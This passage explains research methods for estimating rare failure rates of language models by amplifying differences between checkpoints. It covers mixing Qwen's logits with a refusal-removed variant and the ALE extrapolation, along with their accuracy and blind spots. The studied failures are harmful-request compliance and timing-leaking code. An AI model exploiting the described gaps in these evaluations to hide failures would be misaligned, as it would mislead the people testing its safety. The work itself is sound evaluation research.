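Two groups have used amplification to measure the rates that Goodfire's method overstates. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that others had modified to remove its refusals. They measure how often the model complies with a harmful request in mixtures where compliance is fairly common. The logarithm of that rate falls in nearly a straight line as the original model's share grows, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. These estimates separated requests that the model sometimes obeys from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts, with up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. This result concerns how well the method ranks requests, and its estimated rates could still be inaccurate.

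*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) requires only the checkpoints before and after safety training. It extrapolates backwards from the tuned checkpoint, through the starting one and beyond, until a rare failure becomes common. In the main example, a model fine-tuned to write secure code occasionally writes code that compares two secret tokens in a way that leaks information through its running time. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

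A single setting of λ is enough to estimate both the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm. The two models' probabilities can be used to calculate how quickly each failed answer's log probability would change as λ rises, and the average of these changes over the failures is exactly the slope of the log failure rate. If that slope were −1.7 per unit of λ, the tuned model, which is 5.5 units away, would have an estimated failure rate of 0.12 × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 100,000.

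The slope has to stay roughly constant over that distance, but it flattens when failures become very common. Reichherzer and colleagues choose a safe starting point without labelling any answers by tracking how the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint grows with amplification, which approximates the shape of the failure curve. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, while direct testing can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

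Both methods rely on the amplified model failing in the same way as the real one. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's work gave a counterexample. Suppose the safe model uses one insult once in 100,000 answers and another once in a million, and the unsafe version always insults users with the rarer one. Adding more of the unsafe version makes only that insult more common, so the estimate misses the other and is about 11 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and amplification didn't always reproduce them all.
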